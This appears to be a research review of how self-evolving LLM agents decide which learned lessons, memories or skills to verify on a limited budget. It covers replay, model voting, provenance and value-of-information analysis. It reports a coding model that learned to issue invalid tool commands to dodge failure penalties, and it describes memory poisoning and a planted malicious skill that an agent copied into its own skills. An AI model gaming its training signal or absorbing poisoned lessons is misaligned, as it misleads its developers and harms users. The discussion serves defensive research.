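# How a self-updating agent should divide limited checking among the lessons it might learn

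## What does a self-updating agent learn, and why can it not check everything?

A self-updating agent is a program, built around a large language model, that changes itself as it works by keeping something from its tasks and using it in later ones. Researchers mostly call such systems self-evolving agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines one as an agent whose own observations, actions or feedback update some stored state that later shapes its behaviour. This excludes a chatbot that looks up answers in a fixed library, because nothing it does changes the library. The field is young. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 108 methods by which programming agents update themselves, of which only two date from 2023 and 75 from 2026.

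Some of the lessons an agent could keep are wrong, and finding out which ones usually takes far more work than writing them down. An agent with limited means for testing has to choose which ones to test. Auditors, customs inspectors and statisticians faced similar choices long before agents existed.

A coding assistant that works on a company's software might meet 1,000 candidate lessons in an ordinary week. These are pieces of information, rules, skills or training examples that it could add to its memory or weights. Some are its own notes on finished tasks ("the test suite hangs unless you clear the cache first"). Others are corrections from users, claims from web pages that it read while debugging, or skills that other agents have published. The assistant has the budget for a thorough test, or full check, of only 100. These figures are invented, but the prices below suggest that they are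 plausible.

Even a user's correction is only a candidate lesson. "Don't touch that file" may apply only this afternoon or permanently. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections into lasting rules. The system leaves out instructions that concern a single task and keeps feedback inactive while its meaning or scope is unclear.

Admission is the step at which a candidate lesson becomes part of what the agent will later use. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between when the agent observes something, proposes an update, adopts it, and reuses it. Seconds or weeks can pass between these steps. To stop a bad lesson before it has any effect, a check must come between proposal and adoption.

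### Where a lesson can go

The simplest place to store a lesson is text memory, a set of short notes that the agent adds to its prompt when they look relevant. Anyone can read, correct or delete a note.

A lesson can also become a skill, which is a written procedure or script in a library the agent picks from. Skills take longer to inspect, because a reviewer has to understand the code and also guess when the agent will call it. Version control makes it easy to restore an earlier file, but parts of the bad one may already have been copied into other skills. Zhou and colleagues single out a related kind of update, to the harness, which is the code that runs the agent's working loop and controls, for example, when to retry or stop. A harness can be versioned and reverted like any other code, but a bad stopping rule affects every task, whereas a misleading note affects only the tasks that retrieve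 it.

The deepest place an agent can store a lesson is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no line of text that someone could read and delete to remove the lesson, so rolling it back means loading an earlier saved copy, which also discards everything else the model learned in the same batch. None of the 14 products in the survey by Zhou and colleagues publicly documents updating weights from one customer's repository.

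Pooled updates can teach a model lessons that nobody wrote. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours, after running it through a set of evaluations. The team had been discarding training examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty for failing. No reviewer could have found this lesson by reading a list of updates, because it existed only as a shift in behaviour.

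### What a full check costs

A lesson needs its own evidence, separate from whether the agent succeeded at the original task. That evidence can come from replay, a source lookup, a held-out test or human review. A passing test supports the agent's patch under the conditions of the test, but it gives little support to the general rule the agent then drew from the episode. A failed attempt may also contain a sound diagnosis.

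Replay means running a task with and without the lesson and comparing the results. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SEDM*, package each finished task with its inputs, settings and summaries of what outside tools returned, so that a replay needs no live environment. They then compute a score

S = ΔR − a·Δt − b·Δn,

where ΔR is the change in task reward when the lesson is in the prompt, Δt the extra time, Δn the extra tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and a and b set how heavily time and tokens count. The lesson enters memory if S reaches a threshold. One weakness is that the replayed task is the one from which the lesson came, so a good score is thin evidence that the lesson helps anywhere else.

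Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, instead replay each candidate skill on 14 separate tasks, which gives better evidence. With their gate in place, their agent used between 0.77 and 0.94 million tokens per attempt at a task. If the replay tasks are of similar length, running a candidate skill through all 14 once would use roughly 11 to 13 million tokens, and repeating the runs to average out luck would use more. (The paper describes replay as needing no calls to a language model, which presumably means no calls to a model acting as judge, since the agent under test is itself a language model.) For the coding assistant, 100 such checks a week would take more than a billion tokens, and 1,000 would take more than ten billion. Replay also uses about as many tokens as the tasks it repeats, so each check uses more when an agent moves on to longer tasks.

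Looking up a source takes far less work where it applies. GitHub stores facts about a code base with citations to the lines that support them, and its Copilot assistant checks those citations against the current code before using a fact. This works well for "the configuration lives in this file" but less well for "this library is slow under load", where the source may be one stranger's blog post. A lookup can confirm that the post supports the claim without showing that the post is right.

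A held-out test measures the updated agent on tasks that played no part in producing the update. It is close to the only way to check a change to the weights. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide when an agent may drop its written records of a skill after training on them. The test compares the retrained model without the records to the original model with them, on reserved examples. The agent removes the records from its retrieval store only if the retrained model's score meets both a margin relative to the original and an absolute minimum. A failed update does not undo earlier approvals. Such a test takes computing time, and the more often an agent selects its updates on the same tasks, the less its scores on them indicate how it will do on new ones.

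Human reviewers can catch problems that tests don't cover, such as a rule that doesn't fit the way a team wants to work. Zhou and colleagues call human judgment "sparse, costly, and sometimes subjective", and only 5 of their 108 methods use it to build or select updates, while 99 use the results of running code. At ten minutes a lesson, reviewing one week's 1,000 lessons would take a person about four working weeks.

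### Four decisions and five symbols

The agent can admit, reject, check, or hold each candidate lesson. Checking gives the agent better information, but it must still choose whether to admit or reject the lesson. Holding a lesson means storing it where it can't influence anything. Shang and colleagues, for example, start every new skill in a "Cold" tier, where it is on record but invisible to the agent. A good lesson does no good while it is held. If 900 lessons a week are held and the agent never has the budget to check them, it has in effect rejected them.

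Five symbols cover most of what the choice depends on:

- p is the probability that a given lesson is bad (wrong, useless or harmful).
- L is the loss if the agent admits a bad lesson.
- g is the gain from admitting a good one.
- c is the cost of one full check.
- B is the checking budget for a period. In the running example B pays for 100 checks, so B = 100c.

If rejecting a lesson is worth zero, admitting it unchecked is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average, where p is the probability that the lesson is bad, g is the gain from a good lesson and L is the loss from a bad one. Suppose a good lesson saves one hour of work and a bad one wastes 20. A lesson that is 95% likely to be good is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 hours, a slight loss. So a small p alone does not make a lesson safe to admit unchecked. Real checks sometimes pass bad lessons and fail good ones, whereas in simple models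 a full check always shows whether a lesson is good.

### Why a bad lesson costs more than a bad answer

A wrong answer spoils one task, and the user often notices, whereas a wrong lesson can affect many later tasks. Karunanidhi (2026) writes in *Utility Under Attack* that a false statement, once accepted into memory, is "retrieved into every future session that matches it". L therefore grows with use. L can also be close to zero, because a bad lesson that is never retrieved does no harm, and checking it brings no benefit. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of EvoMap, a network on which agents share what they have learned, where 98% of more than 1.5 million shared items have never been reused.

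A bad lesson can do harm beyond its own reuse, because agents write new lessons with the old ones in view. Shang and colleagues let an agent collect skills for five rounds without testing them before adding them. Its success rate on 50 command-line tasks peaked at 62.3% and then fell to 50.0%. Deleting the eight skills they had identified as the sources of harm recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Deleting every later skill derived from those eight as well raised the recovery to 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between two versions of a file had led to two more, for merging and rebasing code. Both remained after the original skill was deleted, and they kept failing.

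The percentages deserve little weight. On 50 tasks, 1.7 points is less than one task, and the confidence bands are about 30 points wide. Part of the decline may also come from the number of skills in the prompt, which grew from 105 to 179 between the peak and the end. The mechanism is more believable, and it also appears elsewhere. In Zhou and colleagues' EVOMAL experiment, an agent copied parts of a planted malicious skill into its own skills, where they remained after the original was gone.

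Rollback, which means removing an admitted lesson and where possible what the agent built on it, is an imperfect substitute for checking. It requires provenance, a record of where each lesson came from and which steps it passed through, and Shang and colleagues note that existing skill libraries don't record which skills were in view when the agent wrote a new one. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists as an open problem how to remove the memories an agent derived from a code change when someone reverts that change. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) traces which later steps depended on a faulty memory and reruns the affected ones, but it can't take back an irreversible act in the outside world. If the coding assistant has deleted a customer's data because of a bad note, removing the note won't bring the data back.

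This raises L for lessons that many others will build on or that permit irreversible actions. It does not show that every lesson needs a full check before admission, because a narrow, short-lived note with a clear record is still easy to withdraw.

### Error, staleness and poisoning

Lessons go bad in different ways. GitHub (2026) wrote that its biggest concern in designing Copilot's memory was "outdated, incorrect, or even maliciously injected memories", and these three categories work well enough for classifying bad lessons.

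An agent can learn a wrong lesson without anyone trying to deceive it. It may misread a log, credit the wrong step for a success, or turn a fix for one project into a rule for all of them. This can happen even when the material it learns from is correct. In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang found that a model got worse at puzzles it had already solved when it repeatedly rewrote their correct solutions into general lessons.

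A stale lesson was right when the agent admitted it but has since become wrong, for example because a library changed its interface or the team moved a file. No check at admission can catch this, so the agent needs to check the lesson again later or give it an expiry date. Copilot does both, validating memories against the current code before use and dropping them after 28 days (GitHub, 2026).

In poisoning, someone deliberately places a bad lesson where the agent will pick it up, on a web page, in a shared skill library, or in the output of a tool. The attacker needs no special access, since reading such material is part of the agent's job. The danger depends heavily on what the attacker can see. A fixed attacker prepares the bad lessons once and doesn't react to what happens to them. Karunanidhi studied a fixed attacker who knows roughly what users will ask but writes the false statements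 in a single pass. The damage was severe, and he describes it as a lower bound. An adaptive attacker watches what the agent checks or admits and chooses the next lesson accordingly. Someone who publishes skills and can see which ones the coding assistant starts to use can already do this.

When bad lessons come from honest error or a fixed attacker, their share p in a source such as web pages or shared skills doesn't depend on the checking rule, and the agent can estimate it from past checks. But an adaptive attacker responds to the checking rule, so p changes with it. A source that was clean for a year because nobody attacked it can become the worst one within a week after the agent stops checking it.

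Suppose that 300 of the assistant's 1,000 weekly lessons come from web pages, where one in ten is bad, and 700 come from other sources, where one in a hundred is bad. Suppose too that the assistant admits whatever it doesn't check, and that its checks never err. Using all 100 checks on web pages catches ten bad lessons a week on average, while spreading them evenly across all lessons catches 3.7. Checking only web pages therefore catches more bad lessons now, but it leaves the other 700 lessons unchecked, and an attacker who notices can put a poisoned lesson among them with no risk of it being caught. Under the even spread, that lesson would have a one-in-ten chance of being checked whatever its source. Each check that the assistant moves from web pages to other sources reduces the number of bad lessons caught that week by 0.09 on average.

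## How do present agents check what they learn?

Most agents that store lessons have no rule for deciding which ones to check. According to the survey *Always-On Agents*, the typical memory system has a fixed policy of storing whatever looks reusable when a task ends. The survey found no widely used criterion for what to keep that also considers a memory's source and authority. Apart from defences against poisoning and statistical gates on self-modification, the systems that do check lessons mostly test all of them, or accept the safest-looking ones and send the rest to a person. Experiments in which an agent cannot check every lesson are rarer.

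### Replaying every lesson

SEDM, Xu and colleagues' replay system, draws one candidate lesson from each finished task, replays the task with and without it, and admits the lesson if its score reaches a threshold. That score also becomes the lesson's starting weight. For each later query, the system ranks lessons by weight times similarity to the query, so a lesson that helped a lot in its test outranks an equally relevant one that barely passed. The weights then change with experience, and the system removes lessons that keep lowering the reward.

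Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model. On FEVER, which tests checking claims against Wikipedia, the score rose from 57 with no memory to 64 with replay-tested lessons, and to 66 when the weights also governed retrieval. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it rose from 34 to 37 and then 39. G-Memory, a rival system that stores everything, scored 62 on FEVER and 38 on HotpotQA. SEDM therefore did slightly better, and on FEVER it used about two-thirds as many prompt tokens (2.47 million against 3.62 million). The experiments didn't include a version of SEDM that admits every lesson untested, so it is unclear how much the test itself contributed. SEDM also did much worse than another memory system, A-Mem, on part of LoCoMo, a set of questions about very long conversations. On the questions that need several pieces of evidence, SEDM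 scored 12.1 and A-Mem scored 45.9.

These token counts cover answering the questions, and the paper gives no separate figure for the replays. Each paired test takes two more runs of the task, or one if the original run can serve as the comparison, so testing every lesson this way would roughly double or triple an agent's work. The replays can run in parallel and need no live environment, so the agent may not have to wait long, but the tokens still cost money.

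### Asking other models to vote

Reading a lesson takes less work than replaying it. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, rely on reading. Their framework, EDV (execute, distil, verify), builds a memory from practice tasks:

1. Two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four attempts and picks the best, putting compliance with the task's rules ahead of accuracy, and accuracy ahead of efficiency. It then writes one to three candidate lessons.
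3. The two models that attempted the task review each candidate separately against the record of all four attempts, with instructions to reject by default. A lesson enters memory only if both approve it.

The vote tests whether a lesson fits the evidence, but nobody reruns the task with the lesson in the prompt to see whether it helps.

The design targets an error that Zhu and colleagues call the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes a mistake, explains it away and stores the explanation. Suppose an airline's rules forbid paying for a changed reservation with a travel certificate. When the system refuses the certificate, the agent may conclude that it did the steps in the wrong order, and store advice to reorder them and try again. Human annotators looked for this error in lessons stored from retail tasks with at least one failed attempt. They found it in 22% of lessons when the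 agent reflected alone on a single attempt, and in 5% under EDV.

To measure the vote on its own, the researchers had people label a pool of candidate lessons as correct or incorrect, then applied different admission rules to the pool. Four in five candidates were correct. One reviewer alone would have rejected 60% of the incorrect lessons and the other 68%, while requiring both to approve would have rejected 88%. In a pool of 100, this unanimous vote would admit about 66 of the 80 correct lessons and 2 of the 20 incorrect ones.

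A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If these two had erred independently, 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% of the bad lessons would have got past both. The actual figure was 12%, so their mistakes on this pool seem to have been close to independent. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons the pool held, and they warn that different models may share errors.

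Whether the unanimous vote is worth losing 14 good lessons depends on L, the loss from a bad lesson. If a good lesson saves one hour and a bad one wastes 20, as in the earlier example, admitting all 100 candidates loses 320 hours. Using either reviewer alone still results in a loss, while the unanimous vote gains about 18 hours. If a bad lesson wastes only one hour, all four rules gain between 60 and 64 hours, so there is little reason to hold the vote.

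On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, a model with EDV's memory completed 85.1% of tasks not used to build the memory. It completed 76.4% without memory and 81.1% with a rival method that compares four attempts by one model but holds no vote. On the retail tasks, the vote raised EDV's score only from 87.1% to 88.6%, and adding a similar vote to the rival method raised its score from 86.0% to 86.4%. Most of the improvement seems to come from making several attempts and comparing them.

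Bad lessons affect performance on the tasks that retrieve them. Zhu and colleagues selected cases in which the agent's ordinary retrieval returned a lesson that people had confirmed as a trap. With the lesson in place, the agent repeated the old error in 50% of 60 runs and succeeded in 40%. With the lesson removed, it repeated the error in 30% and succeeded in 55%. With a corrected lesson, it repeated the error in 20% and succeeded in 65%. A check that repairs a lesson can therefore be more useful than one that only rejects it.

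EDV used 1.85 times as many tokens to build its memory as reflection on a single attempt, and the review accounted for only 0.10 of that. The total seems low for four full attempts instead of one, so it deserves some caution, but the review does appear to use few tokens compared with a replay. Reviewers see older memories in the same part of the prompt as the official rules, so an old error could lead them to accept a new one, and this risk grows with use. The experiments could not show whether this happens over months of use because the researchers froze the memory before testing it.

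### Bad lessons from correct solutions

EDV's reviewers compare a lesson with the record of what happened. Zhang gives a reason to do this even when the record is perfect. The experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which a solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. It then received the correct solutions one at a time and updated its written lessons after each. After ten rounds of this its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to about 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share the model failed, but the results in the body put the failures at about 46%.)

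When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it stayed at 100% on the 19 puzzles, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. This suggests that its original successes were not just lucky ones that would have faded anyway. Zhang also ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory in at least one of ten attempts. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 38.5% after ten rounds, and 13 of the 33 puzzles went unsolved in all ten attempts.

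Repeated rewriting caused much of the damage. In a longer run of 400 steps, a model that rewrote its lessons in the usual way scored 43.2%. It scored 50.0% when it could add lessons but not edit old ones, and 70.0% when it also couldn't see the old lessons while writing new ones. Keeping the raw solutions and writing no lessons gave 76.6%. Zhang illustrates the decay with a lesson that GPT-5-mini wrote about recolouring the largest object in a grid. The first version gave maximum size as an example of what to look for. After 49 rewrites, the lesson was to find the maximum of some numeric attribute, with no mention of size.

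Checking an episode doesn't verify the lesson an agent draws from it, and each rewrite of that lesson is a new candidate to check. An agent that revises its whole memory every week therefore has to divide its checking budget among more candidates as the memory grows, even if it experiences nothing new. Adding notes without editing the old ones avoids this, and keeping the raw episodes makes it possible to check the notes against them later.

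### Counting copied observations once

Agents often treat repetition as a sign that a lesson is true. If five agents report that a test server fails every Friday, they may have noticed it separately, or all five may have read the same out-of-date page. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) presents GovMem, a policy based on this distinction. GovMem first groups similar observations into one candidate lesson and records where each came from. It then estimates how much independent support the lesson has, treating observations that share a source, a prompt, a tool or an earlier event as dependent. Next it looks for evidence against the lesson and for limits on where it applies, such as a particular software version. Finally, it admits the lesson, rejects it or sends it to a person.

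The researchers measure the false promotion rate, which is the share of automatically admitted lessons that should have stayed out. On synthetic data, admitting whatever agents repeated gave a rate of 59.7%. GovMem brought this down to 4.0% while admitting 96% of the good lessons and sending 15.1% of all candidates to review. The synthetic data contained the kinds of copying that GovMem looks for, so real records are a harder test. Qi and colleagues had people label 120 candidate lessons from their own project's records and compared several rules on them:

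| Rule | Admitted automatically | Sent to review | Share of admitted lessons that were bad | Share of good lessons admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit whatever agents repeat | 120 | 0 | 44.2% | 100% |
| Count distinct sources and check scope | 105 | 5 | 37.1% | 98.5% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 to judge | 72 | 45 | 9.7% | 97.0% |
| Review every lesson without independent support | 61 | 59 | 3.3% | 88.1% |
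| GovMem | 31 | 83 | 3.2% | 44.8% |

GovMem's 3.2% is one bad lesson among 31. On the 35 candidates held out during development, the rate was 11.1%, consistent with one bad lesson in nine. A drop as large as the 90%-plus seen on synthetic data could easily arise by chance here, because the interval runs from 0 to 37.5%. The simpler rule of reviewing every lesson that lacks independent support made about as few errors, admitted twice as many good lessons and sent fewer to review. The evidence therefore favours checking whether observations are independent, but not the other parts of GovMem.

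The review burden is the larger obstacle. GovMem sent 69.2% of the candidates to a person. At that rate, the coding assistant would send 692 of its 1,000 weekly lessons to review, but it has capacity for only 100 checks. At ten minutes each, the 692 reviews would take about 115 hours. Even the GPT-5.5 judge would send 375 lessons to review.

Qi and colleagues then examined public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. From 361 candidate lessons they chose the 133 that seemed most consequential, and two reviewers labelled each one. The reviewers judged none safe to admit automatically, rejecting 114 and marking 19 for further review. Eleven of the 133 had passed an automated gate that looked for signs of verification, and the reviewers rejected all eleven. The apparent signs of verification were usually standard output from a testing tool, a file listing or the agent's own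 commentary on its debugging.

Coding agents may still learn lessons worth keeping. The researchers picked 72 of the 133 lessons because GovMem had admitted them and they already looked suspicious, and they set a strict standard for safety. The two reviewers also agreed on only 58.6% of labels, mostly because one would reject a lesson that the other would send to review. These caveats do less to explain the failure of the automated gate, because a lesson can be marked "tests passed" even though no test checked the lesson itself.

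### Two checks for six memories

If a reviewer can't look at everything that GovMem flags, someone has to choose what to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) left that choice to the agents. The experiments concern lessons that are already in memory and may have gone stale, so they test checking before use rather than before admission, but checking is limited in both cases.

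In the main scenario, a model acts for an invented software company and inherits six one-line memories, each linked to an archived source record. One memory says, in one wording, that promotional pricing raised new accounts by 31% but cut renewals by 12 points, and that the company should treat it as unsuitable for repeat use. On day 76 the model sees a business problem and five possible actions. It states a provisional plan and names up to two memories whose records it wants to read. On day 79 it gets the records, learns that a competitor has cut prices again, and decides.

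In half of the episodes, a newer record from day 68 withdraws the warning about discounts. The memory still contains the warning, and nothing the model sees on day 76 shows that it has changed. If the model asks for the record, it gets both the old and new versions, so one check always reveals the correction.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI asked for the record behind the memory with the warning in 20.1% of episodes in the first run and 23.1% in a repeat with new wording. Choosing two memories at random would have included it 33.3% of the time. The warning made the memory seem settled, and the models checked other memories instead. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with a neutral clause and left the rest of the memory's positive message in place, the models asked for its record in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes.

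In one published transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to try in-product messages to make users more active. It used its two checks on the memory that supported this plan and a related memory about shortening onboarding, the steps that introduce new customers to the product. It also cited a warning about discounts as a reason against promotional pricing, without asking to see the record behind it.

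After a newer record withdrew the warning, the models still followed the warning in 77.3% of episodes in the first run and 74.7% in the repeat. Across both runs, they chose the discount in all 69 episodes where they had asked for the newer record, but in only 3 of the 231 where they hadn't. So the models readily accepted the correction when they saw it, and nearly all of the failures came from not asking for the record.

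Nakayashiki then kept the budget at two records but replaced one of the model's choices with the record behind the warning. In the first run, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150, a gain of 74.0 percentage points. The gain was 72.7 points in a repeat and 61.3 in a second scenario, about choosing a supplier. The supplier figure is probably too low, because the scenario's text gave the model a three-day deadline for a change that would take six weeks. With that sentence corrected, the gain was 73.3 points. A later run that interleaved the conditions showed a gain of 80.7 points. Ten more models, for a total of sixteen, gained 62.0 points on average, and all ten improved.

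When the record confirmed the warning, forcing the six original models to read it changed their decisions by at most 2 points, so it is unlikely that models simply favour any record they are shown. Models also differed in how often they checked. In the first run, Claude Opus 5 never asked for the key record and gained 88 points from the intervention, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed it in only 24% of episodes and gained 16. In a later run Sonnet 5 missed it in 64%, a change that Nakayashiki could not explain. A single measurement of a model's checking habits may therefore not predict its later behaviour.

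The size of the budget mattered as well. Nakayashiki varied it from one check to four:

| Checks allowed, out of six memories | Models asked for the key record | Random choice would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

With four checks, the models did better than chance, and forcing them to read the key record added only 10.7 points. They checked the warning only after they had checked the memories behind their own plan. An agent with 100 checks for 1,000 lessons is much closer to the top of this table than the bottom.

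### A one-sentence rule

To force the right check, a developer must know which record matters, and the developer of a real agent doesn't know that. Nakayashiki therefore tried instructions that don't identify the record. One told the models to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions under consideration. In this test, three of the six memories stated such limits, and only one of them was stale. With a single check, the instruction raised the share of episodes in which models checked the stale memory from 0.3% to 43.7%. Picking at random among the three limits would give 33%. With two checks, models checked the stale memory in 99.7% of episodes, and decisions that matched the current record rose from 16 of 150 to 150 of 150.

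Other instructions did not help. Telling the models to prefer their oldest memories changed neither their checks nor their decisions. In another experiment, each memory displayed the date of its latest source record, which showed that three of the six memories had newer records. The models did not measurably shift their checks towards the one that mattered. The dates showed that something had changed, but not whether the change affected the decision.

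The successful rule worked partly because the stale limit happened to apply to the action that became tempting on day 79. If the stale memory were something else, such as an outdated description of how a system works, a rule that prioritizes limits would use its checks on warnings that are still correct. All of the evidence comes from one author's work on six-memory stores in two scripted settings, and it does not show how often real memories go stale.

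The models also may not have chosen badly given what they knew. On day 76 none of them planned to offer a discount while the warning stood, so checking the memories behind their actual plan was reasonable, and Nakayashiki does not claim it was irrational. The error mattered because the situation changed three days later and the models got no second chance to check. The harm was also mild, since a model that obeys a withdrawn warning misses an opportunity. In the opposite case, where the memory had lost a warning that the record still contained, the models checked more often but still acted against the record in 21% to 23% of episodes.

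### Screening before replay

The one-sentence rule narrows six memories to three before the model checks any of them. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, tested similar narrowing on repairs to failed runs. A repair replaces one action in the run with another and lets the agent continue from there. Developers can train an agent on repairs that work, so a repair is similar to a candidate lesson.

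The researchers took failed runs by small open models and proposed several repairs at up to three points in each. The thorough way to choose among the repairs is to let the agent continue from each one several times. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, this took about 107 replays per failed run. The researchers reduced the number of replays by having a planning program pick one repair at each point, then replaying only that repair and the original action.

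In ALFWorld, with 30 replays per failed run, the screen chose repairs that raised the success rate of the deployed agent, Qwen2.5-7B, by only 4 percentage points less than the thorough method did. The researchers also compared the two methods at nearly equal budgets on failures they had selected as repairable. There the screen beat a single replay of every candidate by 22 points, because it could replay each surviving candidate several times and so relied less on luck.

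In WebShop, a simulated online store, the screen's preferred action was the best available repair in only 29% of failed runs for one model and 20% for the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, the screen's reward was 0.26 lower than thorough replay's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replaying every candidate once, with the model's randomness turned off, lost only 0.13. More replays can't recover a good repair that the screen has discarded, so the result in ALFWorld also depended on what did the screening. When a language model's first suggestion replaced the planner's choice, the surviving repairs included the best one in 22% of runs instead of 81%, and the loss rose from 4 to 55 points.

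The planner also had access to the full state of the simulated house, including the contents of closed cupboards. That information usually isn't available in real work, so the ALFWorld figure is better read as what an excellent screen could save than as what a developer should expect.

Liao and Liang also found that replay results depend on which model does the replaying. When the larger Qwen2.5-14B chose repairs for the 7B agent in ALFWorld, its choices were worth 25 points less than those the 7B agent made with the same number of its own replays. Twenty replays per candidate by the larger model were no more useful than two by the agent itself. A version of the 7B agent that had trained on repairs was even worse at choosing them for its predecessor, with losses of 55 to 60 points. After that training, the agent no longer needed a repair in 73% to 82% of the places where the old version had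 needed one. Passing a replay test is therefore evidence about one version of one agent, and a weight update can make that evidence outdated even when nothing in the outside world has changed.

### Leaving the choice to the agent

Some evidence supports giving agents discretion over their own memory. In Zhang's experiments, agents that could choose between keeping a raw solution, deleting it and turning it into a lesson generally did better than agents that had to write lessons at every step. The agents with a choice mostly kept the raw solutions. But when four recent models had full control to inspect, revise and delete their memories, all four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above where it started.

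Together with Nakayashiki's results, this suggests that an agent should run the checks itself but not choose them when it can make only a few. Its own replays predict best whether a lesson will help it, and it usually accepts a correction once it has read one. But it starts by checking the memories behind its current plan, so it may never reach the one that would change that plan. For the coding assistant, this suggests setting the order of checks outside the task, using a written rule based on what would happen if a lesson were wrong.

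Even a rule that sounds sensible needs testing. In Nakayashiki's experiment, checking the oldest memories first changed nothing. A developer can find out whether a written rule helps before relying on it. This is harder with an agent's own habits, which in Sonnet 5's case shifted between two runs of the same scenario.

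## Which lesson is worth the cost of a check?

A check is worth running only if its result could change whether the agent admits or rejects the lesson. The agent can therefore calculate the value of each check from the chance p that the lesson is bad, the gain g, the loss L and the check's cost c.

### The value of a perfect check

Without a check, the agent takes the better of rejecting the lesson and admitting it, and gets

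max(0, (1 − p)g − pL).

With a check that never errs, the agent admits the lesson only if it is good. It gains g with probability 1 − p and pays c either way, for an average of (1 − p)g − c. The difference between the two, before subtracting the cost, is the value of the check:

min(pL, (1 − p)g).

A check avoids the expected loss pL if the agent would otherwise have admitted the lesson, and recovers the expected gain (1 − p)g if the agent would otherwise have rejected it.

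Each of three example lessons saves an hour if it is good and wastes 20 hours if it is bad, so g = 1 and L = 20. The last two columns show what a check is worth to an agent with a cruder policy for unchecked lessons.

| Probability that the lesson is bad | Worth if admitted unchecked | Value of a check | Value if the agent admits everything unchecked | Value if the agent rejects everything unchecked |
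|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.979 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | −9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

A check is most valuable when admitting and rejecting the lesson are equally good, which happens when p, the probability that the lesson is bad, equals g/(g + L), or about 0.048 here. Lessons more suspicious than this are less worth checking. At even odds, for example, the agent would reject the lesson without a check, so checking helps only if the lesson turns out to be good, which happens half the time. If a check takes a quarter of an hour, the agent should admit lessons unchecked when p is below 0.0125, reject them unchecked when p is above 0.75, and check those in between.

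This depends on the agent being free to reject a lesson it hasn't checked. In the earlier web page example, the assistant accepted whatever it didn't check, and an agent like that should check its most suspicious lessons first. An agent that rejects everything unchecked should start with its most trustworthy lessons, because those are the most likely to be good lessons that it would otherwise reject.

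Decision analysts developed this way of valuing information in the 1960s. An early example shows that the amount of uncertainty about something is a poor guide to the value of resolving it. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and its competitors' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Learning the competitors' lowest bid would raise the company's expected profit by 27/96, while learning its own cost would raise it by only 1/96, even though the first range is just twice as wide as the second. If the company knew the competitors' bid, it could decide whether to win the contract and at what price, whereas knowing its own cost would change its bid only a little.

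### Checks that make mistakes

If m is the share of bad lessons that a real check passes and f the share of good lessons that it fails, an agent that follows the check gets

(1 − p)(1 − f)g − pmL − c.

The check is worth buying only if this beats both admitting and rejecting the lesson outright.

The unanimous vote in Zhu and colleagues' EDV passed 12% of the bad lessons in a labelled pool and rejected about 17.5% of the good ones. For the lesson with p = 0.05, a vote that accurate would be worth 0.66 hours, compared with 0.95 for a perfect check, before subtracting the time either takes. For the lesson with p = 0.001, following the vote would yield 0.82 hours, less than the 0.98 from admitting the lesson unchecked, because the vote would reject too many good lessons. The lesson with p = 0.5 would still have a 13% chance of being bad after passing the vote, which is too high to admit it when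 a bad lesson wastes 20 hours. With these numbers, the vote has value only if p is between about 1% and 26%.

An error-prone check can also do harm when an agent uses it on everything. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer questions and then check its own answers, changing any that failed. On the everyday reasoning questions of CommonsenseQA, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, because the model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, checking every answer left accuracy at 93.4%, while checking a selected 3.0% raised it to 94.5%.

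Nearly all of that gain came from 38 of the 1,319 answers, which a length limit had cut off. Checking raised accuracy on these from 16% to 53%. Checking all the finished answers lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. A controller that used simple facts, such as whether an answer had been cut off, did as well on GSM8K as one that used a trained language model. But Dip and colleagues also found that a longer limit on the first attempt gave the same accuracy with fewer tokens and no check. An agent may likewise do better to use some of its checking budget to write better lessons.

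Repeating a check is useful only if the second result adds something to the first. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) applies this to models that check other models' outputs. Its policy accounts for how much the checkers' errors overlap before requesting another check, and it used about 3.4 checks per item.

### Ranking checks and setting a price

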